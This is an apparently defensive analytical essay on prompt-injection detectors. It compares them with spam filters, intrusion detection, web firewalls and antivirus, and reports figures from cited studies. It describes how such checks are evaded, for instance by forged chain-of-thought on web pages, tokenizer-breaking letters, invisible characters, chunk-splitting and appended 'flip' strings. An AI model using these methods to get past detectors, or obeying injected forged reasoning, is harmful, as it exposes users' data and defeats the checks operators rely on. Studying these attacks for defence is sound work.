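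The detector still protects users. In the pile of ten million documents, it lets through one injection out of 100. If the software withholds flagged documents automatically, its users lose one harmless document in 1,000, whatever the number of attacks. The low share of real alarms is a problem when a person has to check them, because that person reads about 100 harmless documents for every injection and will probably start to approve flagged documents without reading them.

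### A hundred attempts on one mailbox

A low FPR does nothing against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates per attempt from a public competition, ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, that chance exceeds 99.9%, and eight attempts are enough for an even chance.

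Halving p, the success rate per attempt, halves a mass attacker's yield, as it did for spammers. A persistent attacker loses less, especially when p is high. Over 100 attempts, halving a p of 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one success from 39% to 22%, while halving a p of 8.5% lowers it only from nearly 100% to about 99%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, but real attacks meet neither condition. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the formula to show how a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, but warns that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

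The formula overestimates the success of repeated attacks when some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed on 5 of 100 tasks and never on the other 95. The attack success rate is 5% after one attempt per task and still 5% after a hundred, while the formula predicts 99%. The competition results suggest a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded on 13 of 37 tasks. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded on about 30. The comparison is rough because participants spread their effort unevenly, but the gap is large.

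When the organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against one of the Claude or GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who finds an attack that works therefore has a much higher chance of success than 0.5% when he reuses it. He can also search for one using his own account with the same assistant, so the victim receives only one email, however many attempts the attacker made.

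Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what follows if each target has its own fixed success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For large N,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α)

where C and α depend on how the probabilities vary. The share of unbroken targets then shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than (1 − p)^N, because the easy targets fall early and the hard ones remain. Their experiments concern jailbreaks, not injections. In one of them, a method that makes small changes to the wording was weaker than a rival on the first attempt and stronger by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead.

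Published results for prompt injection are also lower than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

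| Model | One attempt | k | Measured ASR@k | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 and badly wrong for a hundred. No single value of p can reproduce both results, so a tester has to measure ASR@k at the k that matters. That k is 1 for a mailing to a million strangers, and may be hundreds for an attacker trying to rob a particular executive. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had an ASR of 2.0% within 15 attempts, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% for a single attempt.

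### The cost of one miss

A spam message that gets past the filter usually wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. An injection that gets past an email assistant's defences can make the assistant send a private contract to a stranger, which can't be undone. The victim may not even find out, whereas spam in an inbox is visible to its reader. In one of the competition's tasks, a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack counted only if the assistant's answer hid what had happened.

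The two costs determine when a filter should act. Blocking a flagged item is worthwhile if

P(attack | alarm) · cost of a miss > P(harmless | alarm) · cost of a false alarm

Graham's spam filter blocked messages with a spam probability above 0.9, which suits a reader who minds losing a real message about nine times as much as seeing a spam message. When only 1% of alarms are real, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Leaking a contract is easily that much worse than delaying a newsletter, so a detector can be worth running even if nearly all its alarms are false.

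If the model behind the detector is already resistant and would obey only 0.5% of the injections that reach it, most of the detector's correct alarms prevent nothing. A successful attack would then have to do about 20,000 times as much harm as a false alarm for the detector to be worthwhile. If the attacker has already tested a text on the same model and it succeeds 50% of the time, the factor falls back to 200. A detector is therefore more useful against attackers who test their texts first than against mass attacks, provided that it recognises those texts.

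Some successful injections do little damage. One of Zscaler's two campaigns told coding agents to buy a bogus software licence for $3, and in Zscaler's own trial 4 of 26 models paid. This resembles pill spam, which takes small sums from many people. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who say the impact grows with the AI system's privileges. An assistant that can only summarise a page can mislead its user, while one that can also send mail can leak the whole inbox. The software developer Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, says training has made attacks much harder but still advises against deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage.

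### What a trained model escapes

A trained model's false positives appear as tasks it refuses, abandons or leaves undone. It doesn't raise alarms for an operator, so nobody has to sort real alarms from false ones or gets used to dismissing them.

The base rate still applies to those mistakes. If 1 in 100,000 documents contains an injection and a model wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless documents, it spoils about 100 tasks for every injection it meets, the same proportion as for the detector. But each of the model's mistakes can do less damage. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas a filter's block is final because the model never receives the text.

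A model's false positives are harder to count than a detector's. A detector logs every document it withholds, so an operator can take a sample and work out the FPR. When a model skips a colleague's request to attach a form, no log entry records that as an error. A model can also resist an attack without reporting it. Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages containing real injections, and the closed-source models, such as GPT, followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials and mentioned the injection in 201. In most of the other trials they wrote the summary without mentioning the injection, so the user would not have known about the attempted attack.

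That silence matters against a persistent attacker, because repeated attempts can eventually get past learned resistance. Somebody who sends 100 injections to a resistant model may fail 99 times without anybody noticing, while the same 100 emails would set off about 99 alarms in the detector. If one sender in 100,000 is an attacker, a single alarm raises the probability that a given sender is an attacker to 1%, and a second raises it to about 91% if the two alarms are independent. A weekly security newsletter that quotes an injection in every issue breaks that assumption, because the detector will flag it every week.

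## Inputs that the filter and its target read differently

A detector can catch 99% of injections only if it reads the same text as the model it protects. Before a program judges or uses an input, its parser turns the raw characters into something structured, such as the fields of a form. Two parsers can interpret the same characters differently, which is called a parser differential. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to disguise the attack, because it can sit in a part of the input that only the target reads.

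### Packets that only one side accepts

Engineers met this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which search the packets crossing a network for attack signatures. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) describe it in detail in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, and note that Vern Paxson presented several of the same attacks at about the same time. In their simplest example, an attacker sends the word ATTACK one letter per packet and adds a packet with the letter X that the target computer will reject. The detection system accepts the extra packet, reads ATXTACK and finds no match for its signature, while the target reads ATTACK. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. In evasion, the detection system rejects a packet that the target accepts, and reads ATTCK.

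An attacker can send a packet that reaches the detection system but not the target by using the counter that every packet carries. Each router lowers the counter by one and drops the packet when the counter runs out. If the detection system is closer to the attacker than the target is, the attacker can set the counter so that the packet passes the detection system and expires before it reaches the target. Fragments of a packet can also overlap. When two fragments carried different data for the same position, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux sometimes kept the newer. A detection system that watches both kinds of computer cannot read the fragments correctly unless it knows which operating system each computer runs.

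A detection system has to accept exactly the packets its target accepts. If it accepts more, it is open to insertion, and if it accepts fewer, it is open to evasion, so making it stricter does not solve the problem. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial systems, and all were vulnerable to both attacks. Some of the faults were easily fixed bugs, such as a failure to verify a checksum. Others were harder to fix because the packet doesn't contain the information that determines how the target will treat it.

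### One request with two boundaries

A web application firewall has an advantage over these systems because it can refuse or change a request before the application receives it. But it still has to parse the request. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that firewalls and applications parse differently.

Many web forms, especially those that upload files, arrive in a format called multipart. The request's header announces a boundary, a string that the body then uses to separate one field from the next. The researchers' example is a request that announces two boundaries:

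1. The header gives the boundary "fake-boundary" in the usual way. It also gives one in two numbered pieces, "real-" and "boundary", a method that an internet standard allows for splitting up a value.
2. The firewall takes the ordinary value and ignores the numbered pieces. Between the fake markers it finds one harmless field, so it lets the request through.
3. The web framework, the library that reads forms for the application, joins the two pieces and looks for fields between the "real-boundary" markers.
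4. There it finds a field that the firewall never examined, containing a script meant to run in a visitor's browser.

The script is not disguised at all. The researchers had checked that the firewalls' standard rules block it in an ordinary request.

To find more such requests, the team used a fuzzer, a program that generates variations on a valid input. It changed everything except the attack itself and produced 373,670 requests. The team sent these through five firewalls with default settings (Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor, Amazon's AWS WAF and the open-source ModSecurity) to six web frameworks, or seven counting Node.js's basic HTTP module separately. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the framework then extracted the attack from it. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, because most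 firewalls let through malformed requests they can't parse, even though applications usually can't parse them either.

The team then discarded every bypass that contained an unnecessary change. This left 1,207 across the pairs of firewall and framework, of which 557 used JSON, 351 multipart and 299 XML. Some depended on a stray control character inside a field name. Others left out the header that declares the body to be JSON, which some firewalls use to decide how to read the body.

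Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 gives 0.3%, but that isn't an attacker's chance of success. The count depends on which variations the fuzzer tried, and an attacker needs only one that works against a particular pair, which he can then reuse. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how often real attackers use this method.

The paper's abstract lists AWS among the firewalls with confirmed bypasses, but its results show that AWS was the only one of the five that the team did not bypass. The researchers also cite the AWS result to support their view that strict parsing works, so the abstract is evidently wrong and the 1,207 bypasses concern four firewalls. The team found no AWS bypass in several hours of fuzzing, which does not prove that none exists. The four affected vendors acknowledged the reports. Cloudflare was working on a fix, and Microsoft was replacing the ruleset the team had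 tested, so the figures describe these products as they were in 2024.

A bypass that relies on the multipart format works only on sites that accept that format. The researchers collected 100 "forgot password" pages from popular websites and excluded about half, for reasons such as a CAPTCHA. More than two thirds of the rest submitted the form in the plain format that browsers use by default, and only two used multipart. When the researchers converted the plain requests to multipart, more than 90% of the sites still accepted them. An attacker can therefore send requests in the format on which the two parsers disagree, even to a site whose own form doesn't use it. But the sample was only about 50 pages, and the researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so they didn't learn how many had a firewall or how many of those firewalls would have failed.

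### Passing on only what the filter has read

The detection systems that Ptacek and Newsham studied could only watch traffic, but a program in the path of a request can rewrite it. Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, which stands in front of the firewall, parses multipart requests strictly according to the grammar in the internet standards, and writes a new request from the result. The parser has nowhere to store a deprecated or malformed element, so the new request cannot contain one. If the original breaks the rules too badly to parse, the normaliser rejects it. Otherwise, the firewall and the application both receive the new request, which leaves very little room for them to parse it differently.

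The team tested the normaliser on 63 bypass requests drawn from every type of multipart bypass it had found. The normaliser rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

The remedy doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for about 70% of the bypasses. The researchers expect little delay if vendors build the strict rules into their firewalls, but they did not measure it. Lost traffic could be a bigger problem. Applications tolerate sloppy requests partly because some legitimate programs send them, and a strict parser rejects those requests. The normaliser accepted all the valid requests that the team borrowed from the test suites of three other programs, but real clients send less tidy requests than test suites do. The researchers accept that vendors have to weigh security against what their customers' systems need, and don't blame them for the gaps.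 If the strict parser blocks a paying customer, the operator will probably relax it, just as operators raise the threshold of the Core Rule Set.

### Files and attachments

Antivirus has the same weakness, but worse, because a scanner has to parse many more formats than a firewall does. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes two ways to exploit it. The first attacks the step where the scanner identifies the file's type, so that the file looks like one type to the scanner and another to the user's computer. For example, the first 254 bytes of a TAR archive can hold any content, including the bytes that identify a different format, and a scanner that relies on those bytes may never unpack the archive. The second attacks the next step, where the scanner finds the parts of the file worth scanning, so that the scanner and the user's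 computer read the file's structure differently.

The two researchers found 45 such exploits and tested them on 36 antivirus scanners with five very simple viruses. They counted an exploit as successful only if the scanner recognised the original file but missed the altered one, and the altered file still opened or ran normally. Every scanner failed at least once. The most effective exploit got past 35 of the 36, and a few worked against only one. Three also got past the scanner that Gmail used at the time, although the researchers didn't know which product it was. The exploits never changed the viruses' code, and the scanners had signatures for it. A test of how many known viruses a scanner recognises in ordinary files would not reveal this weakness.

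Email attachments travel in the same kind of multipart format as uploaded files, with boundaries between the parts. A mail scanner and a mail program could therefore identify different starting points for an attachment, even before either opens it.

Jana and Shmatikov doubted that anyone could simply write a better parser. Many formats have incomplete specifications, and the programs that open them accept broken files in ways that change between versions. A scanner would have to reproduce the mistakes of every program that might open the file. A scanner that follows even a sensible-looking rule, such as skipping part of an archive because its checksum is wrong, will miss a virus there if the user's program ignores the checksum.

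### A detector with a different vocabulary

An injection detector and the main model often use different tokenizers to divide text into tokens. *TokenBreak* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, exploits this difference by altering the text slightly so that the detector's tokenizer no longer produces the tokens the detector has learned to associate with attacks. The main model can often still recognize the original words.

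The result depends on the detector's tokenizer. WordPiece, a common method, starts from the left and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary. If a spammer puts a stray letter in front of "lottery", WordPiece may break the word into fragments that a spam filter doesn't associate with spam. Unigram compares ways of splitting the whole word and picks the most probable, which is likely to be the stray letter followed by "lottery". Byte-pair encoding builds words by merging pieces that frequently occur together, and a stray letter can disturb the order of the merges.

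The measured effect on injection detectors was modest. Altered versions of injections that the detectors had originally caught got past them 11.9% of the time with WordPiece, 2.09% with byte-pair encoding and never with Unigram. A WordPiece detector that catches 99 of 100 injections would catch about 87 after the change. WordPiece models that screen for spam or toxic language did far worse. These figures don't cover whether the injection then worked on the target. To check that the target still understood the altered text, the researchers used only a very small language model, and a larger one would probably understand it better.

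These rates can't be compared with Jana and Shmatikov's finding that all 36 scanners failed. They counted a scanner as vulnerable if any of 45 exploits worked on it, while *TokenBreak* counts how many individual attacks still work after one kind of alteration.

Invisible characters cause similar problems. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that are invisible and others that look exactly like ordinary letters. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes how attackers can insert them to mislead automatic fact-checkers. A character outside a model's vocabulary turns a familiar word into an "unknown" token or splits it into the wrong fragments. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) lists invisible characters as a proven way around guardrails, a common name for filters such as injection detectors, but gives no success rates.

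An operator can deal with many of these characters by normalising the text, that is, deleting the invisible ones and replacing the lookalikes before either program reads it. As with web requests, this has a drawback. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and many emoji consist of several symbols joined by another invisible character, so a rule that deletes all of them would damage harmless messages.

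The filter may also read less of the text than its target does. Small classifiers often read at most 512 tokens, while the main model can read a whole book. If the software cuts the text off at the classifier's limit, an injection further down reaches the model unscreened. Scanning the text in pieces avoids this, but each piece can set off a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per piece, a harmless document of 40,000 tokens, or about 80 pieces, has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.999^80) of setting off at least one alarm, if the pieces are independent. An attacker may also be able to split an instruction across two pieces so that neither looks suspicious alone.

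The hardest gap to close arises because the detector is less capable than the model it protects. Developers usually build it on a smaller model because it has to be fast. Red Hat points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or a role-play that the main model can decode but the detector can't. The same goes for a cipher or a language that the detector hardly knows. Red Hat gives no rates for this either. A detector as capable as the main model would understand more of these texts, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

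Normalising works for web requests because standards define what a valid request looks like. No standard defines everything a language model can understand, so a program that decodes text for the detector covers only the encodings its programmer thought of. A stronger main model makes this problem worse because it can decode more. Text hidden in images and sound adds to the problem.

A detector that screens the model's actions instead of its inputs avoids some of this problem. A command to forward the inbox looks the same however the attacker hid the instruction that caused it. But the attacker can ask for an output that looks harmless, as in the attack on Slack AI, where the secret was in the URL of an ordinary-looking link.

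### The role a model infers

Learned resistance avoids a problem that affects every separate filter, which may read an input differently from its target, because the model that resists an injected instruction is also the one that reads it. The model can't follow an instruction it can't decode, and a stray letter that hides a word from a detector helps the attacker only if the model still understands the word. However, the application around the model also interprets the input, because it decides which text comes from whom.

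Chen and colleagues describe how an application puts a web page or an email in a message with its own role, such as "tool", and a library joins all the messages into one string with markers between them. Like StruQ's front-end, a well-written library keeps every text in its role, but imitation markers or invented replies inside a text can still mislead the model. The application has an exact record of the roles, but the model has to infer them from the string.

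*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use role markers to tell their own reasoning from other people's text. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and are trained to act on its conclusions. The researchers wrote fake reasoning in the style of the model under attack and placed it in a user's message or on a web page. A model that went by the role markers would treat this text as somebody else's opinion. The researchers sent each attack once, without revising it in response to the model's behaviour.

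In the first experiment, the user was the attacker, and the team used 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. In the second, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page where the attacker had hidden an instruction to upload the file. The team tried this 100 times.

| Experiment | Models | Without fake reasoning | With fake reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a chat | gpt-oss and o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
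| Harmful request in a chat | GPT-5 family | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Instruction on a web page | All models tested | 0–2%, but 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

The attack's success depended much more on the style of the fake reasoning than on its content. Forgeries that justified a harmful request with an absurd argument, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible arguments. When another model rephrased each forgery to make the same argument without the target's characteristic way of writing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

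That pattern suggests that the model mistakes the forgery for its own reasoning, but it might instead recognise the text as foreign and follow it anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Ye and colleagues built role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, putting the same passages inside each of five role markers so that only the marker distinguished the roles. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This figure was 83% with no markers and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's. In a larger test on four models, text written in a user's style still scored 76–88% as user text when marked as tool output.

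The probes' readings also predicted which attacks would work. The team ranked 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file by how strongly the command registered as user text. The success rate was 2% in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, though only the text around the command changed. Some of the wordings that made the command register most strongly as user text simply claimed that it came from the user.

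This is a parser differential inside a single system. The application has recorded a text as tool output, but the model processes it largely as if it came from the user. As with the firewall and the web framework, the attacker controls the features that make the two readings differ. The fault is harder to repair here because StruQ's front-end can delete forged markers from an email but not a writing style. Another model could rewrite every web page in a neutral style, much as the researchers did with their forgeries, but it would have to read the injection itself and might lose details that the user needs.

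The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models resist injections by memorising known attacks and not by perceiving roles. Role markers had some effect, since user-style text registered less strongly as user text inside tool markers than inside user markers. Rephrasing a forgery also changes more than its apparent author, and may simply make it less persuasive. The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep the roles further apart. A model could also combine memory of known attacks with a weak perception of roles. Even so, the attack on the web-page agent raised success rates from almost zero to more than half, so these models' resistance to ordinary injections did not carry over to a new disguise.

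Developers can also train models on the new disguise. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated attacker came up with fake reasoning in a search result on its own. GPT-5.6 has therefore presumably been trained on such forgeries. Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of training has a drawback if the model still can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery, because a model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning must also distrust its own. Similarly, a model that learns to be suspicious of uploading files will hesitate when their owner asks it to upload them.

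The probes might serve as a detector. Ye and colleagues ask whether software could compare the role the application assigned with the role the probe measures, and flag an attack before the model writes anything. Such a detector would have no tokenizer or length limit of its own, because it reads the model's internal state. But it would have to avoid flagging forwarded conversations and help-forum pages, which contain harmless text in a user's style inside a tool's message.

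## Adding harmless content until a detector changes its verdict

A statistical detector can miss an attack even when it processes every word of the input correctly, because harmless words also affect its score. In benign-feature padding, the attacker leaves the attack unchanged and adds harmless-looking content until the score falls below the detector's threshold. The method began with spam, and researchers have since used it against a commercial antivirus product and injection detectors.

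### One term for every word

A naive Bayes filter treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence, as if words occurred independently of one another. It starts from how common spam is, and then adds one term for each word:

score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

In Graham's collections, "cash" occurred in 20% of spam messages and 0.6% of legitimate ones, so it adds ln(33), or about 3.5. A word equally common in both adds nothing, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative term.

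Suppose a message scores 6 and the filter blocks anything that scores 2 or more. The spammer appends words that contribute −0.5 each, which need to be only about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Nine of these words lower the score to 1.5, so the message goes through with its advertisement intact.

Graham's formula is the same sum in another notation, starting from equal odds of spam and legitimate mail. His filter counts only the fifteen most extreme words, so mildly harmless ones have no effect. But a word with a spam probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, which exactly cancels a word with a probability of 0.99.

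### Good words

Wittel and Wu (*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, 2004) added random words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, 943 of the 1,000 versions were classified as legitimate by SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. Words drawn from a whole dictionary were less effective, and adding 400 of them got only 858 versions through. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version.

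All of this rests on a single message, which may have been easy to disguise. Meyer (2004) repeated the test and reported in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, that 781 versions got through with 100 common words added and 986 with 200. In his test, however, the original message had a spam score of only 0.93 before padding.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, had much better data, 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up one weight per word, but maximum entropy training sets all the weights together to best predict the labels. Lowd and Meek then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

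Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spam messages already contained random words. Adding the most common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in a public archive of spam worked far better, and a spammer could choose them without access to the filter.

A spammer who has an account with the mail service can do better by sending himself test messages. He starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the accepted one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. That gives him a message that the filter only just blocks. He adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. With more tests he can rank the good words by strength.

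| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists from public text, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

The first row makes the attack look slightly easier than it is, because it gives the best of four word lists for each filter, and a spammer wouldn't know in advance which list to use. The list that worked best against naive Bayes needed 735 words against maximum entropy. Sending sixty thousand test messages is also reasonable for a spammer trying to reach ten million mailboxes, as Lowd and Meek point out, but not for one trying to reach a thousand.

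The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but adding nine words was enough to get half of the blocked spam past it. It put larger weights on individual words, which made it both more accurate and easier to fool than naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek found that, after retraining, two spam filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attacks. The attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. To retrain the filters, Lowd and Meek padded the spam in 5,000 new messages and added those messages to the training data with extra weight.

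That result is strong, but the retrained filters were apparently tested on the same word lists they had just learned. Lowd and Meek only hoped that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists. Wittel and Wu found that SpamBayes, after training on the original message without the padding, still let through 735 of 1,000 padded versions. They also raised the question of false positives, because a filter trained on padded spam learns to associate the words of ordinary mail with spam. One alternative in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) is to treat every word that a spammer could easily guess as neutral. The filter then relies on words particular to the mailbox owner, which suits a personal filter better than one that serves millions of people.

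### The game inside Cylance's model

A malware detector has the same weakness if it learns what harmless programs look like. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, got past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product turned each program file into 7,000 features and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

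The researchers reverse-engineered the product and found a second mechanism that could overrule the score for files resembling a short list of known programs. One entry was named after a popular online game, later identified as Rocket League. They guessed that the product had once flagged the game by mistake, and that retraining the model to accept it might have left a bias towards anything similar. The model also checked every readable string in a file against a large stored list, and strings are the easiest thing to add to a file.

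So the researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program, and appended them to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Its score rose from −852 to 999. Only 60 KB of the strings mattered, because the rest weren't in the model's list. The added text sits at the end of the file and never runs, so the malware works as before. They confirmed that the altered files ran on machines that Cylance was protecting.

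The same strings worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a set of 384 malicious files, with the strings added several times, 88.54% passed as harmless.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. It changed the parser to look for tampered features, enabled the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the company's estimate of the success rate as 50% and notes that an attacker would need little effort either way. Cylance began sending out its patch on 21 July, three days after the disclosure, but Skylight Cyber reported in September that the trick still worked on the home edition.

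BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had hired, had tried the same technique and some others on the updated product, which caught every altered file. This is decent evidence that the patch fixed the published attack, but much weaker evidence that it would stop attacks using other strings. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough to exploit.

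*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reviews later attacks that added more than loose strings. Inserted content lowered the scores of PDFRATE, a detector of malicious PDF files, from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. For Android, researchers transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and produced an evasive version of every malware sample they tried. Transplanting code takes more skill than appending text, since the app still has to run and look plausible, but a defender can't remove the transplanted code just by deleting the end of the file.

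### Scores that added content cannot lower

Herzog and colleagues trace all these failures to addition. A spam filter adds one weight per word, and many neural networks for malware begin the same way, by adding together one learned list of numbers for each feature. Harmless features can cancel suspicious ones in the sum. A total of 1.5 may therefore come from a slightly suspicious message or from a blatant one padded with nine harmless words, and no later step can recover the difference.

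A monotonic classifier prevents this attack because adding a feature to an input can never lower its score. The simplest way to make a spam filter monotonic is to replace every negative weight with zero. The message that scored 6 then still scores at least 6, whatever the spammer appends.

Removing the negative weights also makes the same filter block some honest messages. An honest message about a cash refund might contain suspicious words that add up to 3.5 and ordinary words that subtract 3. It used to score 0.5 and pass, but without the negative weights it scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. The operator can raise the threshold to 4 to let such messages through, but then every spam message scoring between 2 and 4 also gets through without any padding.

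*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that enforcing monotonicity lowered an earlier malware classifier's detection rate over time by 13%. The idea also works on raw bytes. One model in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* was a neural network with no negative weights, so it could use only evidence that a file was malicious.

The choice of features matters as much as the weights. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an attacker can hardly remove the readable strings from a program, but can easily lower the proportion of any one byte by adding others. A monotonic classifier can therefore safely use counts but not proportions. The paper also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after some change to its features, so a designer can't avoid the constraint by using a different kind of model. The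 designer still has to find features that let a monotonic classifier meet the constraint with little loss of accuracy.

A compromise is to limit how far padding can lower a score. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes classifiers in which all the features that an attacker can easily change can together lower a score by at most a fixed amount. If that amount were 3 in the spam example, the message that scores 6 could fall no further than 3 and would stay blocked, while a message that scores 4 could still get through. Ordinary words could still lower a score somewhat, which protects honest mail with borderline scores.

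Herzog and colleagues think most of the loss is avoidable. Their Android detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position instead of the total. Adding features can raise these values but never lower them. The last stage of the network never lowers the malware score when its inputs rise, so the detector is monotonic. In a test covering 30 months of apps, none of the five families of attack got past it, and it did about as well on unaltered apps as the best detectors without this protection.

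This is a new result in one domain, and the test covered only attackers who add content, not those who delete or disguise the malicious parts. That restriction is fair for malware, because a program that loses its attack code no longer attacks. A prompt injection can be changed much more freely, since any wording works if the model still understands it. A monotonic detector would keep flagging a malicious sentence however much text was added around it, but only if it flagged the sentence on its own.

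### Strings that flip an injection detector

HiddenLayer, the company behind *TokenBreak*, found an attack much like the good-word attack. In *EchoGram* (2025), Schulz and Yeung started with an older version of the company's own detector. It flagged an ordinary injection but classified the same text as harmless after they appended a short meaningless string.

They look for such strings in two ways, which match the two kinds of attack that Lowd and Meek tried twenty years earlier. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can compare public collections of attacks and harmless prompts to find sequences that are much more common in the harmless ones. If the detector learned from similar collections, it has probably learned to treat those sequences as signs that a prompt is harmless. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can append each token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to an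 injection that the detector barely flags. The attacker then tests the successful tokens on 100 prompts of varying strength and keeps those that flip the most verdicts.

Adding a single token flipped a commercial detector's verdicts on several prompts. Against Qwen3Guard, an open model that rates prompts for harmful content, single tokens worked only occasionally. Pairs of tokens worked much better, and pairs found on the smallest version also worked on a version several times its size. Schulz and Yeung, whose company sells security for AI systems, conclude that the training data is at fault, not the model's size. Their examples show that such strings exist, but they give no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often an attacker would succeed.

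The appended strings are mostly nonsense, which the main model can ignore. One padded prompt worked normally on GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time. Padding is most useful to an attacker in cases like this, where it changes the detector's verdict but has little effect on the target. An attacker can also flood the operator with false alarms by inserting sequences that the detector associates with attacks into harmless sentences.

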